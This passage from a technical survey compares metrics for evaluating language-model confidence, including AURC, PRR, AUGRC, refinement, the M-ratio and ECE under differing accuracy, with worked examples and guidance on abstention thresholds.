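$$\text{PRR} = \frac{r-\text{AURC}}{r-\text{AURC}^*} = 1-\text{NAURC}$$

so 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Liang and colleagues define it this way in their survey, and Method C's PRR is 0.68. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) and *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) both use PRR as their main metric.

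PRR has a practical advantage over AUROC because it doesn't require answers to be simply right or wrong. An early version in *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) tracks the squared error of numerical predictions as the least certain ones are removed. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) applies PRR to continuous quality scores for translations and summaries. With such scores, the perfect ranking sorts outputs by quality, and the formula for AURC\* no longer applies because it assumes every error counts as 1.

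*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* prefers PRR because the normalization makes it "resilient to label imbalances". This is true for random and perfect rankings, but for rankings in between, PRR varies with the error rate, as NAURC does. The two-level score in the table above has a PRR of 0.72 at 5% errors and 0.57 at 80%. The paper also gives the range of PRR as 0 to 1, but PRR is negative when a ranking does worse than random. For example, it is −0.61 with errors at ranks 1 and 10.

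#### Versions that differ

Papers that report "PRR" can calculate it over different ranges of rejection rates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) stops at 50% rejection to prevent heavy rejection from inflating the quality of the remaining outputs. *ReDAct* (2026), a study of agents that pass difficult decisions to a larger model, does the same. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to match the share of hallucinations in each.

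The stopping point can reverse a ranking:

| PRR (higher is better) | Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole curve | −0.61 | 0.30 |
| Up to 50% rejection | 0.29 | −0.33 |

Stopping at 50% rejection leaves out the low coverages, where a single confident error has the most influence. This suits a system that will answer most questions, but the resulting PRR no longer equals one minus the ordinary NAURC, so a paper should state the cut-off whenever it reports PRR.

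Some written definitions also leave out the random baseline. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) defines PRR as the area under the method's quality curve divided by the area under the perfect one. With accuracy as the quality measure, random scores would get 0.95 at 5% errors and 0.74 at 30%, so PRR would again depend on the model's accuracy. However, a footnote in the paper says that PRR can be negative. A ratio of areas under curves that never go below zero can't be negative, so the calculation may have included the random baseline. Anyone reproducing such a result should check the code.

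### AUGRC: counting errors as a share of all questions

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) changes the curve instead of rescaling its area. Selective risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The paper's **generalized risk** is the share of all questions whose answers are both accepted and wrong, which equals selective risk times coverage. One of Method C's ten most confident answers is wrong, so accepting those ten out of 20 gives a selective risk of 1/10 and a generalized risk of 1/20.

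The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve is the **AUGRC**. It estimates how often the system gives a wrong answer to a question instead of withholding it, averaged over all coverages. Lower is better, and a model that is always wrong scores the maximum of 0.5.

#### The formula

AUGRC depends only on AUROC and the accuracy, *a*. Averaging over all coverages is equivalent to drawing one answer at random and using its confidence as the threshold. AUGRC is then the probability that a second, independently drawn answer is wrong and passes that threshold, with a tie counting as half.

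- The threshold answer is correct and the other is wrong with probability *a*(1 − *a*). The wrong one then has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC.
- Both answers are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)². By symmetry, the second one has the higher confidence half of the time.

Adding the two cases gives

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

For Method C, this is 0.1875 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.125. Method A gets 0.20 and Method B gets 0.08.

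The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. Subtracting it and dividing by *a*(1 − *a*) leaves 1 − AUROC, so a fully normalized AUGRC would be equivalent to AUROC. AUGRC and AUROC therefore always rank methods identically when the methods score the same answers, and AUGRC adds information only when the answers differ.

On a finite test set, the area depends slightly on how the software computes it. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and averages over all orders of tied answers, which reproduces the formula exactly. Adding up the generalized risk after each answer, as the SELE score does, overestimates the area by *r*/(2*N*), giving 0.11 instead of 0.10 for the ten-answer rankings. This error is the same for all methods that score the same answers, but it can change a close comparison between models with different error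 rates.

#### The five requirements

Traub and colleagues argue for AUGRC by listing what a metric that covers all thresholds should do:

1. It reflects both the accuracy of the predictions and the ranking of the confidence scores.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same.
3. It measures ranking quality in an interpretable way, by how far the order is from a perfect one.
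4. It works with any kind of confidence score.
5. It works with measures of error other than right or wrong.

They find that AURC fails the second and third requirements, while AUROC fails the first, second and fifth. AUGRC meets all five.

AURC violates the second requirement when the ten answers with errors at ranks 1 and 10 are compared with ten others that have errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6. The second set has lower accuracy (0.7 against 0.8) and lower AUROC (0.43 against 0.50), but a better (lower) AURC (0.259 against 0.303). AUGRC orders the sets as expected, with 0.100 for the first and 0.165 for the second.

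This failure depends on using AUROC to measure ranking quality. If NAURC is used instead, AURC always improves with accuracy, as long as NAURC stays between 0 and 1. The third requirement likewise favours counting misordered pairs, as AUROC does. Someone who thinks confident errors deserve extra weight could reject these requirements without being inconsistent.

#### The image benchmark

Traub and colleagues compared AURC and AUGRC using 13 confidence methods on six image datasets. The three best methods changed between the two metrics on five of the datasets. To check that this wasn't due to chance in the test data, they resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the rankings.

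The practical differences are sometimes tiny. On the original test sets, without resampling, the same three methods lead under both metrics on three of the six datasets. On a fourth dataset, BREEDS, one method falls from third to seventh, but its AUGRC is only 0.00003 worse than that of the methods tied for fourth. The benchmark shows that the choice of metric affects rankings, but it doesn't show that this often leads to a much worse choice of method.

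A more convincing case comes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One classifier learned a score for when to abstain, and another used the entropy of its predictions, averaged over several runs with parts of the network switched off. The first classifier was more accurate and had the better AUROC, but the second had the better AURC. In the full comparison, the learned score ranks eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC.

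A few confident errors caused the reversal. The first classifier made 446 errors, and the four with the highest confidence produced the main peaks in its selective risk up to a coverage of about 27%. Traub and colleagues looked at the most confident errors of both classifiers and found highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled images. AURC therefore penalised the first classifier partly for mistakes in the test data.

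#### Results for language models

Language model papers have begun to report AUGRC, though *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) still summarises its results with AURC. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, report both AUGRC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is one minus AURC. They trained three language models to give consistent answers when right and varied answers when wrong, so that agreement between samples would better indicate correctness. Their method had the best average on all three models under both metrics, so these results give no example of the reversals that Traub and colleagues found with images.

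The results do show how much accuracy can hide in an AUGRC. For Llama-3.1-8B, Yu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training that rewards only correct answers:

| Average over four question sets | Accuracy | AUROC | AUGRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.449 | 0.767 | 0.2121 |
| Reward for correctness and agreement | 0.430 | 0.834 | 0.2104 |

AUROC improves a lot, but AUGRC barely changes. Applying the formula to each question set roughly shows why. The ranking term falls from about 0.053 to 0.038, but the term for a perfect ranking rises from about 0.163 to 0.173 because the second model is less accurate. The totals don't exactly match the reported values because the study averages accuracy over 16 samples but treats each question as right or wrong for AUROC and AUGRC. Most of the AUGRC comes from errors that no confidence score could have removed.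 A reader who saw only the AUGRC would miss most of the improvement in ranking.

#### Should accuracy count?

AUGRC includes accuracy by design, so it doesn't isolate how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as E-AURC and NAURC were meant to. The model with 5% errors and random confidence has an AUGRC of 0.025, which is better than the 0.045 of the model with 30% errors and perfect confidence. Accuracy counts for more in AUGRC than in AURC here. A model with random confidence has to be about 95% accurate to match the second model's AURC, but only 91% accurate to match its AUGRC.

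*Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argues that people comparing different models need a combined measure. Listing accuracy and AUROC separately doesn't show which model would do best at selective prediction, since one model may have higher accuracy and another higher AUROC. Traub and colleagues similarly argue that a system can avoid undetected errors either by making fewer errors or by detecting more of them, and that its users benefit either way.

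Galil and colleagues object that such a metric makes it hard to improve confidence methods, because nobody can tell whether a better value came from the ranking or from the predictions. They also give an example in which the more accurate model is less useful. One model predicts stock movements with 95% accuracy and assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Another is right only 40% of the time, but assigns 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. An investor who acts only on the second model's 0.6-confidence predictions never loses money.

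The first model has the better AURC, 0.05 against 0.23. (Galil and colleagues give 0.12 instead of 0.23, which doesn't match the formula for a perfect ranking at 60% errors.) It also has the better AUGRC, 0.025 against 0.18. The second model has the better NAURC and AUROC. If the investor loses nothing by skipping a trade and needs only a few good ones, the second model is better, and a metric that averages over all coverages gives too much weight to trades the investor would never make.

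AUGRC suits a comparison of complete systems when nobody knows how many questions they will have to answer. AUROC or NAURC, reported together with accuracy, is better for judging the confidence score alone.

#### When confident errors should count more

AUGRC removes the outsized weight that AURC puts on confident errors, but some applications need that weight. Suppose a system ranks ten answers by confidence and shows users only the top three. If the two wrong answers are at ranks 1 and 10, users see one of them, but if they are at ranks 5 and 6, users see neither. AUGRC is 0.10 for both rankings, while AURC is clearly lower, and therefore better, for the second, which is the right choice for this system.

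If the system always shows its 30% most confident answers, though, selective risk at that coverage is a more direct measure than AURC. Extra weight on confident errors is easiest to justify when the system will use only its most confident answers but the exact cut-off is not yet known. The labels also have to be reliable, as the CIFAR-10 case shows.

### Refinement: counting misordered pairs

Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, remove accuracy in a different way. They count the pairs in which a wrong answer has higher confidence than a correct one and divide by the number of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Subtracting the result from one gives what they call **refinement**:

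$$\text{Refinement} = 1-\frac{\text{misordered pairs}}{n_1 n_0}$$

Here *n*₁ is the number of correct answers and *n*₀ is the number of wrong answers. The metric is unrelated to the refinement score in the Brier score decomposition.

Gu and Hopkins illustrate the need for refinement with two models that each answer ten questions. The first gets six right and the second nine, and each model's confidence scores misorder seven pairs of one right and one wrong answer. An earlier metric, the reversed pair proportion, divides by the square of the number of answers, so both models get 7/100. But the first model has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs and the second has only 9 × 1 = 9. Refinement is the fraction of these pairs ordered correctly, which is 0.71 for the first model and 0.22 for the second. Random scores would average 0.5, so the first model's scores are better than random and the second's are worse.

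Without ties, refinement equals AUROC. At any accuracy, random scores therefore have an expected refinement of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has a refinement of 1. Like AUROC, refinement gives no extra weight to confident errors.

The definition has a serious problem with ties because it doesn't count a tied pair as misordered. Method A gives every answer the same score, so it has no misordered pairs and gets a perfect refinement of 1, the same as Method B. Method C gets 1 − 3/96 = 0.97 and comes last. Gu and Hopkins tested fine-tuned BERT models on six text classification tasks, using scores that should rarely tie, so ties probably had little effect on their results. Ties would matter a lot for stated percentages or agreement between a few samples. Counting each tied pair as half misordered fixes the problem and turns refinement into AUROC.

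### The metrics side by side

The table applies each metric to the examples above. Refinement counts ties as half.

| | Better | Random scores, 5% errors | Random scores, 30% errors | Perfect ranking, 30% errors | Ten answers, errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Ten answers, errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AURC | lower | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.303 | 0.149 |
| E-AURC | lower | 0.049 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.272 | 0.118 |
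| NAURC | lower | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 | 0.70 |
| PRR, whole curve | higher | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.61 | 0.30 |
| PRR, up to 50% rejection | higher | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.29 | −0.33 |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Refinement (AUROC) | higher | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

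## Comparing confidence across models of different accuracy

Methods A, B and C all score the same 20 answers, so any difference between their metrics comes from the scores. Comparing models is harder because each model gives its own answers and makes its own errors. AUROC depends on which errors a model makes, even though, unlike AURC, it doesn't depend directly on the error rate.

### Each model has its own errors to detect

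*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses AUROC partly because it is "invariant to the marginal class rate". This is true in a narrow sense. If you copied every wrong answer in a test set along with its score, accuracy would fall and AUROC would stay the same. But a less accurate model gets other questions wrong, and those errors may be easier or harder to detect.

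Suppose two models answer the same ten questions and rank them identically from most to least confident. The first model is wrong at ranks 5 and 6, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The second is wrong at ranks 5, 6, 9 and 10. Of the 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct answer has higher confidence in 20, so the AUROC is 0.83. The second model appears much better at recognising its errors only because it makes two more of them, both on questions where confidence was low.

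*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) argues that AUROCs for detecting errors cannot be directly compared between models, because models make different errors and so are scored against different labels. The paper accepts such comparisons when the labels are the same for every model, as when the task is to spot inputs from outside the intended domain.

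Galil and colleagues reply to the related criticism that AUROC favours less accurate models. They note that extra errors can't raise an AUROC that is already 1, and that a model with different accuracy would usually assign different confidence scores too. Across their 523 image classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03, and the classifier with the best AUROC had the fourth-highest accuracy. AUROC therefore didn't systematically favour accurate or inaccurate classifiers. The errors two models make could still affect how their AUROCs compare, since such effects can cancel out over a large collection.

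### Skill limits how good confidence can be

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate skill from bias, describes a more systematic link between accuracy and AUROC. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative.

In the basic model, each sentence gives the judge some evidence, represented by a number. The evidence follows a normal distribution with mean *μ*₁ for negative sentences and *μ*₂ for positive ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The judge answers "positive" when the evidence is above a cut-off. Skill at the task is the distance between the two means, called ***d′*** ("d-prime"):

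$$d' = \mu_2 - \mu_1 = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of positive sentences that the judge calls positive, and *F* is the share of negative sentences that the judge calls positive. The function *z* turns a share into the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. If *H* is 0.84 and *F* is 0.16, their *z* values are about 1 and −1, so *d′*, the difference between them, is about 2. A judge who leans towards "positive" has a higher *H* and a higher *F*, but the same *d′*.

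An ideal judge bases its confidence on the same evidence it uses to answer, and is more confident the further that evidence lies from the cut-off. When *d′* is small, the two distributions overlap so much that even the ideal judge's confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. *How to measure metacognition* gives the extreme case, in which a judge with no skill is right only by chance, so nothing distinguishes its correct answers from its errors.

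If both kinds of sentence are equally common and the judge is unbiased, the error rate is *r* = Φ(−*d′*/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The chance that a random correct answer has stronger evidence than a random wrong one works out as

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{r - \tfrac12 r^2 - \tfrac12\,\Phi(-d'/\sqrt2)}{r(1-r)}$$

| *d′* | Accuracy | AUROC of an ideal judge |
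| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

An AUROC of 0.80 is therefore the best possible result for a judge with a *d′* of 2, but a judge with a *d′* of 3 should do better.

### Meta-*d′* and the M-ratio

Psychologists correct for skill by expressing the quality of confidence in the same units as *d′*:

1. Calculate *d′* from the answers alone.
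2. Collect the confidence ratings for correct answers and for wrong answers separately.
3. Find the *d′* that an ideal judge would need to produce those ratings. This value is **meta-*d′***. Software usually finds it by maximum likelihood, while keeping the judge's lean towards one answer the same relative to *d′*.
4. Divide meta-*d′* by *d′*. The result is the **M-ratio**.

The third step works because each level of skill has its own ideal ROC curve, and these curves don't overlap. If a model has a *d′* of 2 but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66, we can estimate from the table that its meta-*d′* is about 1, which gives an M-ratio of about 0.5. On the usual reading, an M-ratio of 1 means confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower value means some of that evidence was lost. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that a value above 1 means confidence draws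 on extra information.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) used this approach on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences for the first task and 10,000 for each of the others. The table shows five of the nine combinations of model and task.

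| | *d′* | M-ratio | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.668 |

All nine M-ratios were below 1, ranging from 0.65 to 0.90. GPT-5's M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, but its AUROC did, varying with *d′*. Across all nine combinations, AUROC and *d′* had a rank correlation of 0.9. In the last two rows, DeepSeek has the better AUROC, but Mistral has the better M-ratio.

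Those two rows also come from different tasks. When Servajean and Servajean compared models on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed, even on the missing "the" task, where GPT-5's *d′* was more than twice that of the other models. The case against AUROC is therefore stronger for comparisons between tasks than between models on one task.

Besides skill, tied confidence ratings may also have contributed to the change in AUROC between tasks. Ties lower AUROC, and the models used the full five-point scale only for the positive-or-negative task. By the formula above, GPT-5's meta-*d′* of 2.77 on that task implies an AUROC of about 0.88 without ties, close to the observed 0.874. For speech or writing, its meta-*d′* of 2.00 implies about 0.80, but the observed AUROC was 0.726. Coarse ratings could therefore account for roughly half of the drop in GPT-5's AUROC between these two tasks.

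### Limits of the M-ratio

#### Questions with more than two answers

Most questions that people ask language models are open-ended, with no obvious way to define *d′*. Researchers sometimes treat "correct" and "wrong" as the two alternatives. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that this makes the M-ratio uninformative, because *d′* and meta-*d′* then both come from the same table of confidence and correctness. The ratio ends up near 1 however good or bad the confidence is.

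Cacioli had used the M-ratio in an earlier version of the paper, and replaced it with a measure from information theory. It divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

*H* is the entropy of the labels, which is highest when half the answers are correct, and *I* is the average reduction in that entropy from knowing the confidence score. Methods A, B and C get 0, 1 and 0.30. The measure works for any kind of question, but dividing *I* by *H* doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. If accuracy rose from 60% to 95% while each of Method C's two scores kept the same share of the correct answers and the same share of the wrong ones, its value would fall from 0.30 to 0.21.

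Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. On both sets, the new measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC did.

Labelling mattered much more. Cacioli's original scoring software tended to reject correct answers inside longer sentences, so it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA from 43% to 56% and moved its confidence from most informative of the four models to third. Before the correction, less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a perfect inverse rank correlation. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on the other dataset. A labelling rule that is fair for comparing confidence methods on one set of answers can still bias comparisons between models.

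#### Dependence on skill

Even on two-choice tasks, the M-ratio depends somewhat on skill. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on data from people who judged images and rated their confidence. From the hardest to the easiest versions of the tasks, AUROC rose by an average effect size of 2.29 standard deviations. The M-ratio fell by 0.18, which suggests that it slightly overcorrects for skill. Subtracting *d′* from meta-*d′*, instead of dividing by it, gave a measure that fell more, by 0.58. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also finds that both measures depend on skill, but the ratio does so much less than the difference.

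The M-ratio is also unstable when *d′* is small, because it divides by a number close to zero. Rahnev recommends tasks with a *d′* above 1 and at least 100 answers per person. He also warns that an M-ratio below 1 does not necessarily mean information was lost, since other factors, such as mixing questions of different difficulty, can shift the ratio.

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how misleading an unstable M-ratio can be. The study ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 trivia questions in two number formats, one of which stores the model's weights less precisely. Arts questions had the lowest M-ratio of four subjects in the less precise format (0.61) and the highest in the other (1.54), while the subjects' AUROC ranking was the same in both. But every *d′* was below 1, and the questions were open-ended, a format for which Cacioli's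 other paper rejects the M-ratio. The reversal therefore supports following the conditions on the M-ratio more than it supports abandoning the measure on suitable tasks.

#### Different models on the same questions

Rahnev's results describe people doing easier and harder versions of a task, so they don't show that a more accurate model will have a higher AUROC on the same questions. In Cacioli's four-model comparison, the least accurate model on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Base, had the highest AUROC (0.847), and the most accurate, Gemma-2, had the lowest (0.760). Together with the near-zero correlation Galil and colleagues found, this means no simple formula can correct an AUROC for a model's accuracy.

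A higher AUROC doesn't make the whole system better. When each model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, Gemma-2 was right 80.1% of the time and Llama-3-8B-Base 74.0%.

### How accuracy lowers ECE

When a metric compares confidence directly with correctness, a highly accurate model can score well by always expressing confidence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's yes-or-no replies matched its actual performance 90.7% of the time, a higher rate than for GPT 5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly, so replying "yes" every time would have matched more often.

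Park and colleagues separated self-knowledge from the benefit of saying "yes" often by applying the *d′* formula to the replies, with *H* as the share of "yes" replies when the model was right and *F* as the share when it was wrong. Gemini scored 0.68, and the other two models scored 0.94 and 0.95. Unlike the M-ratio, this measure does not adjust for skill.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, prove a similar result for ECE. Suppose that two models have the same distribution of confidence when they are right, with mean *μ*₁, and the same distribution when they are wrong, with mean *μ*₀. They differ only in their accuracy, *a*. If confidence is above accuracy in every bin, ECE is simply average confidence minus accuracy:

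$$\text{ECE} = (1-a)\,\mu_0 - a\,(1-\mu_1)$$

When a model is overconfident and all its scores fall in one bin, ECE is the excess confidence on wrong answers minus the missing confidence on correct ones, each weighted by its share of all answers. If average confidence on correct and wrong answers stays the same, higher accuracy lowers ECE as long as the model remains overconfident. For example, if confidence averages 0.97 on correct answers and 0.92 on wrong ones, ECE is 0.445 for a model that is right half of the time and 0.16 for one that is right 80% of the time.

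The second model's lower ECE is a real improvement, because someone who takes its confidence at face value will be less badly misled. But it gives its wrong answers no lower confidence than the first model does, so the improvement doesn't come from being better at recognizing its errors.

Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families. They compared small models with large ones, and models that reasoned at length with the same models reasoning less or not at all. Eight pairs on five datasets gave 40 comparisons. The more accurate one model was than the other, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's, with a correlation of −0.670 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). This fits the proof, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in ECE comes from accuracy alone, since more accurate models may also assign confidence more sensibly.

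### Three ways to control for accuracy

To separate the two explanations, Yang and colleagues propose three other ways of calculating ECE or the Brier score:

- **Instance-aligned:** keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. The median comparison kept 78% of the questions.
- **Distribution-aligned:** keep all the answers, but change their weights so that the more accurate model has the same weighted accuracy as the other. To bring accuracy from *a* down to *b*, each correct answer gets a weight of *b*/*a* and each wrong one (1 − *b*)/(1 − *a*).
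- **Candidate-aligned:** collect the answers of both models, and have each model rate its confidence in all of them.

For stated confidence on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 71.7%. Their ECEs were as follows:

| ECE (lower is better) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance-aligned | 0.270 | 0.276 |
| Distribution-aligned | 0.328 | 0.400 |
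| Candidate-aligned | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model's advantage disappears on the shared outcomes and becomes a clear disadvantage after reweighting, but it remains when both models judge the same answers.

The winner changed in this way in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models and up to 65% of those between reasoning settings, depending on the confidence method, metric and view. The 65% figure is for agreement between samples under the candidate-aligned view. Reversals were much less common when the models' accuracies differed by less than 0.1. Above 0.1, the rate didn't keep rising as the gap grew.

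Many of the reversals were uncertain. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times, only 122 of the 265 reversals appeared in at least 95% of the samples. For ECE, at least one view changed the winner in 86 of 120 cases. In 31 of those cases, the 95% intervals before and after the adjustment were entirely on opposite sides of zero.

### Reweighting can make good calibration look bad

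Yang and colleagues recommend the distribution-aligned view as the default. This view assumes that a model's confidence on correct answers, and on wrong ones, would stay the same if its accuracy changed. That assumption fails for a well-calibrated model.

Method C shows the problem, in a calculation that does not come from Yang and colleagues' paper. Its ECE is zero at 60% accuracy. Reweighting it to 40% gives each correct answer a weight of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3 and each wrong one 0.6/0.4 = 1.5:

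| Score | Correct, reweighted | Wrong, reweighted | Weighted accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9 × 2/3 = 6 | 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 3 × 2/3 = 2 | 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The reweighted ECE is (7.5 × 0.10 + 12.5 × 0.14)/20 = 0.125, although nothing was wrong with the scores. Suppose another model is right 40% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5, so its ECE is 0.10. Ordinary ECE correctly ranks Method C higher, but the distribution-aligned comparison reverses the ranking and favours a constant, overconfident score.

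Reweighting to a lower accuracy makes every calibrated score between 0 and 1 look too high, because it multiplies the odds of being correct by the same factor at every score, here 4/9. Odds of 9 to 1 become 4 to 1, so answers scored 0.9 are now right only 80% of the time. A calibrated model that really was less accurate would give fewer answers high scores, but the reweighted data keep the original scores.

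In the TriviaQA example, reweighting raised the larger model's ECE by 0.194. The same weights would raise the ECE of a calibrated constant score of 0.717 from zero to 0.303. The pattern at an accuracy gap of 0.1 is ambiguous because a larger gap means more extreme weights, which can produce reversals even between well-calibrated models.

Keeping only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong has a similar flaw, since it also selects answers by whether they were right. Suppose one model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right on 60 of 100 questions, while another gives every answer 0.8 and is right on the same 60 and 20 more. Both have an ECE of zero on the full set. Both are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, so each model's accuracy on those 80 questions is 0.75. On that subset, the first model has an ECE of 0.15 and the second 0.05.

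The candidate-aligned view avoids this problem because it doesn't select or reweight answers according to how each model performed. Both models score the same answers with the same labels, as in a comparison of confidence methods. However, this view measures how well a model judges a mixture of its own and another model's answers, which may differ from how well it judges its own answers alone.

The first two views are still useful for diagnosis. If the more accurate model is also more confident on the questions that both models got wrong, it may be more overconfident on difficult questions despite its lower ECE. Yang and colleagues found that stated confidence and P(True) often stayed high on such questions, while agreement between samples was less extreme. The reweighted ECE shows how calibration error would change if the model made more errors without lowering its confidence. This is a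 useful stress test, but it doesn't measure the model's current calibration.

### Steps for a fair comparison

1. If you are choosing a confidence method, have every method score the same answers from the same model. AUROC, ECE and the Brier score are then directly comparable.
2. If you are choosing a model, give all the models the same questions and use one labelling rule. Check a sample of each model's labels by hand, because the rule may work worse for some models than for others.
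3. Report accuracy next to AUROC and ECE. Also report average confidence separately for correct and wrong answers.
4. Recalibrate each model, then calculate ECE and the Brier score again on held-out answers to see whether any advantage remains.
5. On two-choice tasks with a *d′* above 1, add the M-ratio. On other tasks, don't read a small difference in AUROC between models as a difference in self-knowledge.
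6. If accuracies differ by more than about 0.1, compare the models' confidence on the questions they both got wrong. If reweighting reverses the ECE ranking, check how well each model's confidence matches its actual accuracy before changing the conclusion.
7. Put a confidence interval on each difference by resampling the questions, keeping all the models' answers to a question together.

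## Choosing a metric for abstaining, deferring and routing

When a confidence score is low, a system can withhold the answer (abstaining), send it to a person (deferring) or pass the question to a stronger model (routing). In each case the system compares the score with a threshold, and the right metric depends mostly on how that threshold is chosen.

Franc and colleagues compare three ways to define the task: penalize each withheld answer, limit the error rate among the answers given, or require a minimum coverage. They prove that the best rule in all three cases is to answer when the chance of error is below a threshold. In the first case, the penalties alone determine the threshold, but the system can apply it only if its scores are probabilities. In the other two, the threshold also depends on the mix of questions, so someone has to estimate it from data, but any score that correctly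 ranks the answers by their chance of error is sufficient.

| Source of the threshold | What the score needs | What to report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of an error, fixed in advance | Calibration near the threshold | Average payoff at that threshold |
| Labelled answers and a target error rate | Good ranking, especially among confident answers | Coverage and error rate on new answers |
| Share of answers that people can review | Good ranking around the cut-off | Selective risk at that coverage |
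| Budget for calling a stronger model | Ranking by how much the stronger model would help | Accuracy at each cost, next to random routing |

### The answer-or-abstain rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for some *t* between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected score is

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

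The expected score from answering is positive exactly when *p*, the probability of being correct, is greater than *t*, so the system should answer in that case and abstain otherwise. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points, so it takes three correct answers to make up for one error.

At a threshold of 0.75, Method A abstains on all 20 questions because its scores are all 0.6. Method B answers all 20, earning 12 points and losing 24. Method C answers the ten questions it scores at 0.9, earning 9 points and losing 3. Using labelled answers to choose the best threshold for each method instead raises B's to 0.97, where it answers only the 12 questions it gets right.

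| Points per question at *t* = 0.75 | Threshold fixed at 0.75 | Threshold tuned for each method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0 | 0 |
| Method B | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| Method C | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best method depends on how the threshold is set. With the fixed threshold, the methods rank C, A, B from best to worst, the same as by Brier score. With tuned thresholds, they rank B, C, A, the same as by AUROC. Recalibrating B would have the same effect as tuning its threshold, because its scores would become 1 and 0.

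#### Calibration near the threshold

ECE is only a rough guide to performance at a fixed threshold, because it counts calibration errors that don't affect any decision. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, so the system answers when its confidence is above 0.75. If answers with a confidence of 0.99 are right 84% of the time, they score an average of 0.84 − 0.16 × 3 = 0.36 points. If answers with a confidence of 0.80 are right 65% of the time, they lose an average of 0.40 points. Both groups have a calibration gap of 0.15, but only in the second does the system answer when it should abstain.

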